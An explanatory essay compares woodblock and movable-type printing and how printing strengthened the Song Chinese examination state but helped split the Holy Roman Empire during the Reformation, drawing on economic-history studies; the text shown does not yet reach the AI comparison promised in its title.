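# Why printing strengthened some states and split others, and what this suggests about AI

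## Printing, state capacity and legitimacy: what is being compared

Printing is a way of making many copies of a text from one inked surface. Chinese craftsmen were printing with carved wooden blocks by about 700. Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith in the German town of Mainz, began printing with a press and separate metal letters around 1450. Until then, a European who wanted a book had to find an existing copy and either write it out or pay someone else to. Printing removed most of that labour, which made it useful to governments, churches and their opponents.

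The effects of printing differed greatly between states. In China under the Song dynasty (960–1279), printed editions of the Confucian classics made it easier for men outside the old elite to prepare for the written examinations used to recruit the emperor's officials. In the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German-speaking territories under an elected emperor, printers spread Martin Luther's quarrel with the Catholic Church from town to town after 1517, and the Church permanently lost large parts of the empire. In the Ottoman Empire, which by the later sixteenth century stretched from Hungary to Arabia, hardly anyone printed in the Arabic script for almost three centuries after Gutenberg.

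Printing technology differed between the places where it had opposite results, and what the workmen did shows how much.

### How a page was made

In woodblock printing, a workman planes a slab of pear or jujube wood to the size of two facing pages, usually about 45 centimetres across. A scribe writes the text on thin paper. The workman coats the block with rice paste, lays the sheet on it face down and rubs the paper away, leaving the ink on the wood in mirror image. A carver cuts away the wood around the ink so that the characters stand up from the surface, and can repair a slip with a small plug of new wood. To print, a man brushes water-based ink over the characters, lays a sheet on top and strokes it with a second brush instead of using a press. *The Written Word and the Development of the State* (Cheng, Stasavage and Wang, 2023) puts one printer's output at thousands of copies a day.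 He prints on one side only, and a binder folds each sheet with the blank side inward and stitches the sheets together. Because a scribe writes the original, the method in effect reproduces handwriting, as Kornicki (2025) points out in *Printing Technologies and Book Production in Seventeenth-Century Japan*.

To make movable type, a craftsman cut a letter in relief on the end of a punch and drove the punch into a softer metal such as copper, leaving a hollow in the letter's shape, called a matrix. He fitted the matrix into a mould and poured in molten metal to cast a piece of type, repeating this until he had enough of every letter. The alloy of lead, tin and antimony had to be right, and early printers kept the recipe secret, according to Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, a study of how the press affected European cities. Compositors then arranged the letters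 into lines and pages and locked the pages into a frame called a forme. Pressmen inked the forme, folded a hinged frame holding the paper over it, rolled it under a flat plate and pressed the plate down. The forme was the working unit of the European shop, as *Clustering Running Titles to Understand the Printing of Early Modern Books* (2024) explains. In a folio, the simplest format, each forme held two pages, so a sheet printed on both sides and folded once made four pages. After the run, the compositors broke up the forme and returned the letters to their cases for the next job.

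That last step accounts for much of the economic difference, because after a print run a block printer still has the whole text carved in wood, while a type printer has only loose letters and must set the text again to reprint it.

For either method the average cost of a copy is F/n + c, where F is the cost of preparing the text, n the number of copies, and c the paper, ink and labour that go into each one. Suppose that F is 100 coins and c is 1. A hundred copies then cost 2 coins apiece and a thousand cost 1.10. Now suppose that a hundred readers want the book this year and another hundred will want it in ten years' time. The owner of blocks prints a hundred now and a hundred later, pays the 100 coins once, and averages 1.50. The type printer can set the whole book twice, at 2 coins a copy, or he can print all two hundred now and keep half of them in a warehouse for a decade. (The numbers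 are invented, and carving a page did not cost the same as setting one, but the choice was real.)

*Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023), which traces a family of astronomy textbooks, reports that sixteenth-century academic publishers normally printed a large run to lower the cost per copy, then stored the copies and put a portion on the market each year. Chinese publishers stored the carved woodblocks instead. According to McDermott and Burke (2015), in *The Book Worlds of East Asia and Europe, 1450–1850*, a printer might print from a set of blocks decades after they were carved, and for a different publishing house. Cheng and colleagues repeat an anecdote from 1005 in which the head of the Directorate of Education boasts that its collection had grown from fewer than 4,000 blocks at the start of the dynasty to over 100,000. The Buddhist canon,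 which printers in Chengdu produced between 972 and 983, took 130,000 blocks alone.

Typical print runs are harder to establish. Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?* reports that Gutenberg printed 180 copies of his Bible. It also gives totals of about 20 million volumes and about 30,000 known editions for the first fifty years of European printing. That averages just under 700 copies an edition, or fewer if many editions have vanished without trace. For tenth-century China, Cheng and colleagues cite one scholar's estimate that runs may have reached 84,000, which must be far above the usual number. The owner of a set of printing blocks did not have to decide in advance how many copies to print.

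The two trades also differed in what a publisher needed to start. A complete set of equipment for a European press cost 250 to 600 livres in the early 1500s, which Dittmar converts into four to ten years of a craftsman's wages. Printers also had to buy paper, and they recovered their money only as copies sold, so most needed a backer. A woodblock publisher needed wood, paper, ink, hand tools and people who could carve. McDermott and Burke describe Chinese publishers working behind their houses and in temple grounds, often with family labour, and some of the important ones were in small market towns and villages. Schoolteachers and holders of examination degrees ran some of the provincial firms. McDermott and Burke admit that comparing prices across currencies and centuries is risky, but they quote Matteo Ricci, a Jesuit missionary in late sixteenth-century China, on "the ridiculously low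 prices" of its books.

### Was it one technology?

Judged by the workshops, no. McDermott and Burke conclude that the tools, the organisation of labour and the capital were different enough to help form "two different book worlds". They also doubt that one method descended from the other. European travellers knew of Chinese paper money from the thirteenth century, but the first dated European mention of a printed Chinese book comes from 1514, long after Gutenberg. (The question is not quite closed: Kornicki finds persuasive a recent argument by Kristina Richardson that historians should reconsider the printed amulets of medieval Egypt.)

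Chinese printers did, however, know about movable type. Bi Sheng made it from baked clay in the 1040s, an official named Wang Zhen described wooden type in 1298, and printers had bronze type by about 1490. Most of the trade still used blocks. Angeles (2016), in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, attributes this to the script. An alphabetic printer needs many copies of a few dozen letters, while a Chinese printer needs several thousand different characters, most of which go unused on any given page. Angeles argues that this made blocks the rational choice for a commercial printer. His model also predicts that type would be profitable in certain special circumstances, which closely match the cases in which Chinese printers used it. He finds that blocks did not make printing more expensive in China, so they cannot be the reason that China, on his account, produced far fewer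 books than Europe.

The argument holds for printers who have to make a profit, but a state that wants type badly enough can pay for it. The Tanguts, whose empire lay in what is now north-western China, wrote with more than 5,000 characters, which made type more expensive. Kornicki shows that their government promoted movable type anyway, as the Korean state did. Japanese printers took up type in the 1590s and abandoned it in less than fifty years. Kornicki attributes this to the small reading aids that Japanese readers had come to expect beside the characters, which were much easier to carve into a woodblock than to set in type. Abandoning type was therefore a sensible commercial decision.

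The choice of printing technique cannot by itself explain why printing strengthened some states and split others. If only cost mattered, woodblocks should have worried rulers more than European presses did. Anyone with a carver and a back room could publish, and could move the business if he had to. A European printing house had expensive equipment, usually financed by a creditor, and stood in a town where an official who wanted to close it could find it. On that reasoning, China should have had the turmoil and Germany the calm, but the reverse happened in Song China and Luther's Germany.

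The printing method may explain some of the detail. Woodblocks can be stored and reused, so they suit texts that people will want for generations, such as a fixed syllabus of classics. A printer with movable type has wages to pay and can reuse his letters after every job, so he is always looking for something new to print, and a public quarrel provides it. This is only an inference from the costs, and Chinese publishers also sold plenty of almanacs and popular fiction.

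### From Mainz to two hundred cities

The European press spread fast and unevenly. By 1500, according to Dittmar, printers had set up in 205 cities, about one in nine of those he lists: 56 in Italy, 40 in Germany, 39 in France, 24 in Spain and only 3 in England. Sixty of Europe's hundred largest cities had a press, but important ports such as Marseilles, Bordeaux and Bremen did not. Printing was too new for guild rules, and neither princes nor the Church regulated entry in these first fifty years. The limits were money and know-how. Nearly all the early printers were Germans, most of whom had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, and no one published instructions for casting type until 1540.

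The real price of books fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Dittmar cites a drop of 75 per cent in England by 1530, and a Dutch series in which books by 1800 cost about a sixth of what they had before Gutenberg. The standard estimates of output come from Buringh and van Zanden's *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009), which counts manuscripts and printed books in western Europe over thirteen centuries. It finds average growth of around 1 per cent a year, enough to double production about every seventy years, so output was already rising when the press arrived. But Our World in Data quotes their figure of some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. *Historic trends in book production*, by AI Impacts, finds a sharp break from the earlier trend in the same numbers, but warns that the manuscript data are weak and the break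 may be larger or smaller than it looks. Buringh and van Zanden say the rise after 1450 was probably due to cheaper books and higher literacy.

Chance played a large part in which cities got a press, since many early printers wandered until they found a backer. *The Dominican Order and the Printing Press* (Doucette 2025) adds a religious reason. It finds that cities that already had a monastery of the Dominicans, a Catholic order of preaching friars, were more than twice as likely to adopt the press, and argues that printing served the order's missionary purposes. Friars and printers both favoured large towns, so the result depends heavily on how well the comparison controls for city size. But it fits what the early presses produced, since nearly three-quarters of the books printed before 1501 were in Latin and a large share of print was religious. In many towns, the press served the Church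 first and only later helped to divide it.

Luther's readers, though, were not mainly buyers of Latin folios, and the most useful recent work here is *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), by the economic historian Qiyi Charlotte Zhao. It argues, using evidence on individual products and firms, that printing did much more than make the same books more cheaply. A scribe could work for one rich customer, but a printer needed hundreds of buyers for the same text, so printers turned to shorter and simpler books for people with less money and less schooling. Because the first copy was expensive and each further copy was cheap, two firms with the same title would have ruined each other's sales. They therefore brought out different titles and traded them, which gave readers a wider range of information and opinion than manuscripts had.

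In Dittmar's account, by contrast, books were hard to transport because they were heavy and damp spoiled them. Carrying them the 360 kilometres between Lyons and Poitiers added a fifth to the price, and a Strasbourg printer who saw a market for a Wittenberg title was more likely to reprint it than to wait for a shipment. Part of the disagreement may be due to the type of printed goods. A substantial book could bear the cost of carriage, while pamphlets and other small items, which Dittmar thinks travelled least, spread by reprinting. Reprinting was harder for governments to control. Guards at a city gate could stop a cart of books, but once a printer in each town had reset the text, closing one shop would not stop it from spreading.

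### Separating cause from coincidence

None of this yet shows that presses changed anything, because cities that attracted printers may have been heading for growth anyway. Dittmar uses two standard methods to deal with this problem. The first, difference-in-differences, compares how places exposed to a change and places not exposed to it moved before and after. In his sample of 202 cities, the early adopters had no significant lead in population growth between 1400 and 1500, then outgrew the rest by over 30 percentage points between 1500 and 1600. The inference is sound if the two groups would otherwise have kept growing at similar rates. The second method uses an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Dittmar uses distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's former workmen carried the secret of type outwards, so nearby cities were more likely to get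 a press, for reasons assumed to be unrelated to their own prospects. He predicts each city's chance of a press from its distance and other known characteristics, then tests whether cities with a higher predicted chance grew faster. They did, and the estimated effect of a press, 78 percentage points of growth over the century, is more than twice the estimate from a plain regression.

The estimate is suspiciously large. Dittmar checked it by replacing distance from Mainz with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them. Zhao is still unconvinced. In a separate paper on "distance from" variables, she uses replications and simulations, with Mainz and Wittenberg as examples, to show that such measures frequently produce falsely significant results. The method also requires that distance affect the outcome only through the press,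 which may not hold. The same objection applies to Jared Rubin's test of whether presses spread Protestantism, which used the same instrument. Dittmar's before-and-after comparison is the safer of his results because it does not depend on distance.

A city can grow without its state becoming stronger. In Germany, cities with early presses outgrew the others by only about 4 percentage points between 1500 and 1600, and they grew more slowly over the three centuries to 1800. Dittmar links the slower growth to the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, which depopulated flourishing towns. He does not treat the war as an unrelated outside shock, because print had been critical to the spread of the Reformation. The presses may therefore have enriched towns and also helped cause the war.

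### Strong states and broken ones

State capacity is a government's ability to raise revenue, staff its offices and enforce its rules across its territory. A city council has some if it can find the owner of every badly parked car, send out the fine and collect the money. Historically, the gaps between states could be very wide. Cheng and colleagues put revenue in the early Song at 10 per cent of the economy or more, against about 1 per cent in England and France at roughly the same time. They also compare the ten thousand "capital and court" officials of 1041 with the forty salaried staff of the English Exchequer, the royal finance office, in the fifteenth century. The staffing comparison exaggerates China's advantage because it sets an empire's senior officials against one department of a much smaller kingdom. The revenue figures are a better guide, and even a large error in them would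 leave a wide gap.

Legitimacy is the belief of the governed that a ruler has the right to rule, and it makes obedience easier to obtain. A legitimating agent is a person or body whose endorsement gives a ruler legitimacy. In football, for example, players accept the decisions of a referee who could not force them off the pitch, partly because a football association appointed him. A clergy, a parliament or an examination system can do the same for a king. Fourie describes the usual bargain in Europe, in which a church endorsed a ruler and might ask for tax exemptions, commercial monopolies or land in return. Printing could upset such a bargain by offering the ruler another source of approval or by discrediting the old one. Economists have built a formal model of the ruler's choice for the Ottoman case.

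These terms let us apply the same test to every state. A state counts as stabilised if printing strengthened its existing order in an identifiable way: the government recruited officials from a wider or better-prepared field, raised more revenue, or kept its subjects to an agreed doctrine. Survival is not enough, since states survive for many reasons unrelated to printing. A state counts as fractured if it suffered a lasting religious split, civil war, secession or collapse in which printed matter played a documented part. "Lasting" excludes a riot or a single season of pamphlets. "Documented" means there is evidence that people at the time bought the material, passed it on, banned it or felt obliged to answer it, or there is a comparison between places with and without presses. A new press and a revolt in the same decade do not meet that standard. Saying that printed matter played a part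 in a fracture is also a weaker claim than saying it was the cause.

The labels "stabilised" and "fractured" apply to a particular period and level of government. China can count as stabilised under the Song and fractured in 1911. The Holy Roman Empire counts as fractured even though it kept an emperor until 1806, because the religious split lasted. Some of the princes within it, however, may have gained capacity. Neither label fits the Ottoman Empire while it printed little in Arabic script, but it is a useful comparison for that period as a large state with little such printing.

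The surviving evidence is also likely to understate printing's stabilising effects. A seditious pamphlet tends to leave a record of edicts, trials and replies, while very little connects an official's decades of quiet service to the cheap printed copy of the classics he studied for his examination.

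## China from the Tang to the Ming: printed books and the examination state

Buddhists were the first people in China to print on any scale, and they did it to earn religious merit. They believed that reproducing a scripture or an image of the Buddha could cure illness and purify the soul. From about 660, under the Tang dynasty (618–907), they stamped the Buddha's image onto paper with carved seals, sometimes a thousand times on a single sheet. Cheng and colleagues, who have tried in detail to connect printing with the growth of the Chinese state, say that Buddhists moved from seals to whole printed pages because scribes could not draw and hardly any could write the Sanskrit of certain prayers. A carver had to get a picture or a foreign letter right only once. The oldest surviving dated printed book is a copy of the Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, printed in 868 and dedicated by Wang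 Jie to the welfare of his parents.

Buddhists competed with Taoists and Confucians for followers and the emperor's favour. Taoist priests carried wooden seals with as many as 120 characters as charms against evil spirits, and Confucian scholars took ink rubbings from texts carved in stone. Cheng and colleagues argue that this rivalry drove the invention of printing. Medieval Europeans also had ink, seals and woodcarvers, yet the earliest known European block print dates from 1423. On this account, the Catholic Church had no reason to put scripture into many hands because it had a near monopoly of worship. India is harder to explain, because Buddhism had rivals there too and nobody printed. Cheng and colleagues answer that India had many languages and no common script, whereas Chinese readers who could not understand one another's speech could read the same characters, but they concede that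 nobody can be certain. The common script later helped the Chinese government, since one set of blocks could print books for students in every province.

Officials took up woodblock printing in the tenth century. Between 932 and 953, under the short-lived dynasties that followed the Tang, the chief minister Feng Dao and his colleagues printed the Confucian classics. They seem to have seen this as a cheaper alternative to carving the texts in stone. The Song Directorate of Education, which supervised schools and issued official editions, continued the work. The director who boasted in 1005 of his hundred thousand blocks also recalled that in his youth only one or two students in a hundred could get the classics with their commentaries. Now, he said, the families of scholars and commoners alike owned them. He was praising his own office, so the claim deserves some caution.

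By the twelfth century commercial publishers led the trade, selling scriptures, calendars and almanacs, as well as textbooks and model essays for men preparing for the government's examinations. By the end of the Song, printers had worked in at least 91 prefectures, which were groups of counties. Historians disagree about how many readers they reached. Some think that printed books became common only in the middle or late sixteenth century and that most people went on copying texts by hand. Lucille Chia, who studied the publishers of Jianyang in the south-east, finds that the range of titles under the Song was not much narrower than in the late Ming. If the sceptics are right, many Song students relied on a school's printed copy or a manuscript copied from a printed edition.

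### How the examinations worked

The imperial examinations were competitive written tests for government office, based on the Confucian classics. They began in 587, and from 622 most men could enter. They were already about three centuries old when the first official printed classics appeared, so printing could only change who was able to prepare for them. Under the Tang, the great families used the examinations to keep their hold on office. Very few candidates passed in any year until the reign of the second Song emperor, Taizong (976–997), according to *The Transformation of the Imperial Examination in the Song Dynasty* (Wang, 2025). By then rebellion and civil war had destroyed most of the old aristocracy.

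A Song candidate took his first test in his home prefecture. If he passed, he travelled to the capital for a second, and those who passed that took a third in the palace, in the emperor's name. From the 1060s the examinations took place every three years. Candidates wrote poems, explained passages from the classics and answered questions on policy, and reformers argued for decades over how much weight to give each. The highest degree, the jinshi, led to the better posts. The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) added qualifying tests in the counties, and candidates who passed these gained tax and legal privileges even if they never passed anything else. It also narrowed the syllabus by requiring candidates to write essays in a fixed eight-part form and follow the commentaries of Zhu Xi, a twelfth-century philosopher. In the 1410s the court printed authorised editions of those commentaries and sent them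 to schools throughout the empire.

Very few candidates passed every level of the examinations. HKU Business School's *Beyond the Butterfly Effect* gives pass rates under the Ming and its successor, the Qing, of 1 to 1.5 per cent at the first level, 6 per cent at the second and 17.7 per cent at the last. At those rates, about one in six thousand of the men who started passed them all. Successful candidates could expect an income around sixteen times a commoner's.

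Cheap books made the examinations more competitive by letting more people enter. The historian John Chaffee, in *The Thorny Gates of Learning in Sung China*, estimates that about half of the candidates passed the prefectural stage in 1009, but only one in two hundred by 1275. The number of places hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop came from the growth in candidates. Books, new schools and a richer economy all contributed to that growth, but no one has measured their shares separately.

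Most of the newcomers were not poor, since a boy had to study for years without earning anything. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* describes most scholars as members of the landholding class, and Elman's *The Civil Examination System in Late Imperial China, 1400–1900* (2013) argues that state policy never aimed to turn peasants into officials. But the examinations did open office to lesser landowners and merchants' sons who could never have competed with a Tang aristocrat, and that was enough to change the ruler's position.

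An aristocrat inherited his standing, and an emperor who dismissed him still had to deal with his family, but a graduate owed his standing to a degree that only the emperor could confer. The emperor could also replace any one official more easily because other qualified men were waiting. Even a family whose sons kept failing had a reason to want the next examination to take place, because it had already spent its money on the government's syllabus. Song emperors valued this system and protected it. In 985 Taizong found relatives of three senior officials on the list of graduates and struck them off, explaining that people would suspect favouritism even if they had passed on merit. In 1397 the first Ming emperor discovered that every successful candidate was a southerner. He executed several of the officials responsible and passed a second list of only northerners, although his own support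 had come from the south.

The examination system therefore gave the ruler a source of legitimacy that he ran himself. The Chinese emperor set the syllabus, appointed the examiners and had the final say on the results. Commercial printers spread his chosen texts at their own expense because candidates would pay for them. A European king, by contrast, depended for endorsement on a church with its own head, property and schools.

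The examinations were never the only way into office. In 1213, according to Chaffee's figures, more than half of lower-ranking administrative officials had entered through a privilege that let senior officials place their relatives, and only about two-fifths held the jinshi degree.

### Monasteries and later graduates

Cheng and colleagues tried to test the link between Buddhist printing and official recruitment directly. They reasoned that a prefecture with many Tang monasteries would have had many people who could carve printing blocks. Carvers would pass their skills down the generations, local printers would later use those skills to produce schoolbooks, and more men from ordinary families would succeed in the examinations. Prefectures with more monasteries before 845 should therefore have done better in the examinations under the Northern Song, the first half of the dynasty (to 1127).

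They compared up to 268 prefectures on three outcomes: the number of printing centres, the number of counties with a public school, and the number of what they call "commoner" jinshi. To count the commoners, they took 35,003 degree holders from a biographical database and removed anyone who had a relative in government service in the previous five generations, or whose name claimed descent from a Tang aristocratic house. An obvious weakness is that a man whose relatives went unrecorded would be counted as a commoner. The comparison allows for each prefecture's late Tang population and location, and for differences between provinces.

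The persecution of Buddhism in 845 provided a further check. The emperor Wuzong, a devoted Taoist, confiscated monastic estates, ordered monks and nuns under forty back into lay life and set tight quotas for the rest. His officials dismantled more than 4,600 monasteries and expelled over 260,000 monks and nuns. But some regions had been outside the court's control since a rebellion in the 750s, and in others military commanders sympathetic to Buddhism refused to obey. If monasteries mattered because of the craftsmen around them, their later influence should be stronger in the regions that escaped the persecution.

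The table shows the estimated increase in each outcome for each additional Tang monastery. The last column is the sum of two of the coefficients that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Northern Song outcome | All prefectures | Prefectures that escaped the persecution | Prefectures that suffered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing centres | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Counties with a public school | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
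| Commoner jinshi | 1.13 | 7.17 | 0.62 |

The average effects are small. It would take about eighteen more monasteries to produce one more printing centre. But small effects could still matter locally, because the typical prefecture had only one county with a public school and nearly half had no commoner jinshi. The sizes of the effects are less certain than their directions. Cheng and colleagues write their equation with the logarithm of the number of monasteries but interpret the results as if they had used the number itself, which would imply different effects.

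The persecution check supports them in part. The association with printing centres, and largely that with graduates, is concentrated in the prefectures that escaped the persecution. But more than half of the association with schools remains where the persecution took place, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on lost carvers. Monasteries could also have affected schooling through their libraries and learned monks, and by giving free board and lodging to poor students preparing for the examinations. A district with many monasteries might later have produced more graduates because it had a long habit of study, even if nobody there had carved printing blocks.

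Only about forty prefectures escaped, and they were also unusual. They had roughly half the population of the others on average, and they escaped because they lay beyond the court's reach or had defiant commanders. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the persecution was probably not close to random and that they cannot rule out unmeasured differences between prefectures. They call their results suggestive, which is fair. We would expect this pattern if Buddhist printing had helped to widen recruitment, but other causes could also have produced it.

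The evidence that better recruitment raised revenue is weaker still. Cheng and colleagues point out that income per head in China was only about 50 per cent higher than in England, so wealth alone cannot explain why the Song state's revenue was ten times that of England or France. But none of their tests measures tax collection, and China had large bureaucracies a thousand years before the Song. Printing may have helped to staff the tax offices, but the revenue gap is older than the printed classics.

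### Hiding the candidate's name

More candidates would have made little difference if examiners had kept choosing people they knew. Under the Tang, a candidate could circulate his poems among influential men before the test, and his reputation counted towards the result. The Song government stopped this in stages between 992 and 1037. Clerks covered the name on each exam paper, then copied out the whole text so that the examiner could not recognise the handwriting.

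*Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies these anonymity rules together with a reform that ended local officials' freedom to recommend candidates, using prefecture data from 960 to 1127 and a difference-in-differences design. Influence was most likely to have distorted results in prefectures with prominent families, so the reforms should have had more effect there. After the reforms, the share of successful candidates from commoner backgrounds rose in those prefectures relative to the rest. The commoners who passed also came closer to elite graduates in scholarship and political achievement, which suggests that the examiners were selecting abler people as well as more commoners. The same prefectures had less social unrest.

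The result on unrest bears directly on whether the examinations kept order, because it tracks the same places over time. Its main weakness is that prefectures with and without great families might have diverged even without anonymous grading. Printing was spreading in the same decades, and if books became cheap first where the great families lived, printing caused some of the gain credited to anonymity. Both explanations could hold, because a candidate without connections needed both texts to study and examiners who could not favour their own relatives. Neither printing nor anonymous grading could protect the Song dynasty from foreign armies. Invaders from the north-east took its capital in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest of the country by 1279.

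### Pine soot and bamboo

Other evidence that the supply of books affected examination results comes from the Ming and Qing. The economists Ting Chen, James Kung and Chicheng Ma studied whether places with many jinshi in the past have better-educated people today. They used each prefecture's river distance to the nearest sources of pine and bamboo as an instrumental variable for its number of jinshi. Ink-makers burned pine for its soot, and paper-makers pulped bamboo. Printers close to both had cheaper materials, and students near the printers had more books.

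This works only if books did not travel far. In an early version of the research, Chen, Kung and Ma (2015), in *Institutions, Culture, and Human Capital in the Long Run*, point out that there were no nationwide publishing houses, that transport was very expensive and that county schools owned few books. Yet a serious candidate needed a good deal more than the classics themselves. He needed commentaries, collections of past answers and guides to writing verse. They find that a prefecture with twice as many printed books had roughly a fifth more jinshi per head, after allowing for its prosperity and other characteristics. Prefectures further from the raw materials had fewer. (That version measured distance to ink production, bamboo and mulberry, which paper-makers also used.)

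*Long live keju! The persistent effects of China's civil examination system* (Chen, Kung and Ma, 2020) covers 278 prefectures and estimates that doubling the number of jinshi per 10,000 people leads to 8.5 per cent more years of schooling in 2010. That is about nine months for someone with the average of just under nine years. The simple correlation, which does not use the pine and bamboo data, is 6.9 per cent, according to HKU Business School.

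The link between books and degrees matters more to the history of the Chinese state than the modern result does, but it is open to the objection Zhao raises against measures of distance from Mainz. Rivers carried rice, silk and salt as well as bamboo, so a prefecture with good river connections to the forests may have been well connected in general, and trade could have paid for schooling without any help from printers. Chen, Kung and Ma reply that Western presses wiped out woodblock publishing by the end of the nineteenth century and that the industry moved to Shanghai, so the old printing districts had no special supply of books afterwards. This addresses printing's direct effect on modern schools, but not the wider advantages of a good river.

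The same work quotes a count by the historian Ping-ti Ho that gives some idea of how open the late system was. In that count, 37.6 per cent of Ming and Qing jinshi came from families where no ancestor had reached that level. The rest had such an ancestor, although almost everyone who competed failed.

### Rival critics, banned scriptures and the fall of the Ming

The textbook trade could also weaken the government's control over what counted as a good answer. In *Publishing, Culture, and Power in Early Modern China* (2004), the historian Kai-wing Chow argues that this happened in the late Ming. Publishers brought out collections of examination essays with prefaces and marginal comments by professional critics, many of whom had repeatedly failed the examinations themselves. Candidates bought the collections to learn what was in fashion and wrote accordingly, and examiners ended up judging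 essays by standards the market had set. Some of the new commentaries on the classics openly departed from Zhu Xi's. Literary societies used the same methods to promote their members. The largest, the Restoration Society, published its own anthologies from about 1629 and became influential in court politics when large numbers of its members began to pass the examinations.

Chow's case is good evidence that the state had lost some of its authority over taste and interpretation, but much weaker evidence of a threat to the state, since the critics sold books only because their readers wanted to become officials. Even a failed candidate who edited essays was still serving the examination system. The dispute was about who should judge the essays, and nobody involved proposed a different route to power or source of legitimacy for the emperor.

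Religious sects were further from official control. Luo Qing, a former soldier who preached that believers could find salvation without temples or images, had his main works in print by 1509. Followers reprinted them for generations. Officials in Nanjing banned them in 1618 and ordered the printing blocks destroyed. Sectarian teachers could also raise armies. In 1622 one of them, Xu Hongru, led a rising in Shandong that cut the Grand Canal, the capital's main supply route. Government troops crushed the rising later that year. But the sects had no prince to protect them and no territory where they could replace the official religion. Their congregations were scattered, and most of their members wanted healing and a good rebirth.

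In April 1644 Li Zicheng, a former government courier from the north-west, entered Beijing with a rebel army, and the Ming emperor hanged himself. Within weeks the Manchus, who ruled the lands to the north-east, had driven Li out and founded the Qing dynasty in China. The Ming fell because years of drought and famine had ruined the north, the war against the Manchus had pushed up taxes, and the government could not pay its soldiers, many of whom joined the rebels. Li's supporters won people over, including those who could not read, with songs promising relief from taxes.

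Printing's most plausible contribution to the fall of the Ming was indirect. Factions published attacks on one another, and the divided court handled the war and the famine badly. The publishing may have made things worse, but officials had formed destructive factions long before commercial publishing, and a united court would still have had empty granaries. There is no good evidence that printed matter led men to join the rebel armies or garrisons to change sides, so the fall of the Ming is not a documented case of print helping to split a state. Li's short-lived regime held its own civil examinations, and the Qing held their first national examination in 1646, on the same classics.

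## The Holy Roman Empire: printing and the Reformation

Ming officials could order the destruction of a banned book's printing blocks, but the Holy Roman Emperor had hardly any officials of his own in the towns where German printers worked. Seven electors, three archbishops and four lay princes, had chosen him, and he shared power with several hundred other rulers: princes, bishops who governed their own territories, and the councils of about 65 imperial cities, which had no lord but the emperor. These rulers ran their own courts and supervised their own printers. They agreed on laws for the whole empire at an assembly called the diet, but it was up to each ruler to enforce them, and not all did.

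In April 1521 Luther, a professor of theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, refused before the diet at Worms to withdraw his writings. The emperor, Charles V, outlawed him and forbade anyone to print, sell or read his books. Luther's own prince, the elector Frederick, hid him in a castle. Duke George, from another branch of Frederick's family, ruled the rest of Saxony and did enforce the ban. In 1524 the council of Leipzig, George's main printing town, warned him that its printers faced ruin because nobody wanted the Catholic tracts they were still free to print. Wittenberg, about 65 kilometres away, was printing more than ever. Charles was in no position to make the princes enforce the ban, because he also ruled Spain, spent much of his reign fighting France and the Ottomans, and needed the German princes' troops and money.

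### How a pamphlet spread

Luther's dispute with the Church began over indulgences, which the Church granted to reduce the punishment due for sins, usually in return for a donation. Printers liked indulgences because a certificate was a single sheet printed on one side, and one customer took the whole run and paid cash. Pettegree (2017), in *Print and the Reformation*, describes the Church as the printers' most valuable client, and warns that the affinity between print and Protestantism is "far more often assumed than demonstrated". Melchior Lotter of Leipzig published the confessors' manual for the indulgence campaign that offended Luther, and in 1518 he published the first Catholic attack on him. A year later Lotter agreed to send his son to Wittenberg, with a stock of good type, to print for Luther.

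Luther's works sold well. In the three years after he circulated his Ninety-Five Theses against indulgences in October 1517, he published 65 original works, many of them in German. About half were under eight pages, so a printer could produce them quickly and with little paper. Most appeared first in Wittenberg. Once a single copy reached Leipzig, Nuremberg, Augsburg, Basel or Strasbourg, a local printer could reset the text and have it on sale within two days. According to Pettegree, printers had issued 615 editions of Luther's works by the time he arrived at Worms. Wittenberg's few printers produced 123 books between 1502 and 1516, but the town produced at least 2,721 between 1517 and 1546. Those later books amounted to around three million copies, and Luther wrote a third of the titles.

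Before the Reformation, only about a third of the works printed in the empire were in German or another vernacular. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) compares cities that later became Protestant with cities that stayed Catholic. The two groups had similar printing trends until 1517. Over the next ten years, the future Protestant cities pulled ahead in printing religious works in the vernacular, by an amount equal to half their earlier output. Catholic cities made the same shift later, and those near a Protestant city made it faster.

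Most Germans could not read in any language, so they heard Luther's arguments from other people. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) reports that pedlars recited the titles of their broadsheets to attract buyers, and that somebody in the crowd could usually read out the rest. Preachers, who read the pamphlets and already had congregations, reached far more people. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold 2019), a study of rivalry among printers, describes a common order in which print came first, sermons second and changes in the law last. In Augsburg, reforming sermons began in 1520, soon after a wave of pamphlets. In northern towns, reading groups met in the 1520s and the councils acted in the 1530s. In Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform, a printer and his workmen broke the Lenten fast with Zwingli as their witness. The city arrested them, Zwingli preached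 in their defence, and the sermon was published as a pamphlet.

### Did presses make cities Protestant?

These cases do not show whether a city with a press was more likely to convert. In their 1958 history of the early book, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin called the idea that printing produced the Reformation "ridiculous". Cologne printed more than any other German city in the 1470s and 1480s and stayed Catholic, as did Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked.

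Rubin tested the idea on 756 cities in central and western Europe, of which 178 had a press by 1500. He recorded whether each city was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. The raw figures do not support the theory. In 1600, 29.8 per cent of the cities with an early press were Protestant, against 35.1 per cent of the others. That gap could easily be chance, but it certainly isn't a positive correlation. (Rubin's regression without controls reports a much larger negative figure for 1600, of 20.5 points. This is because it omits the constant term, and so in effect compares the press cities with a coin toss.)

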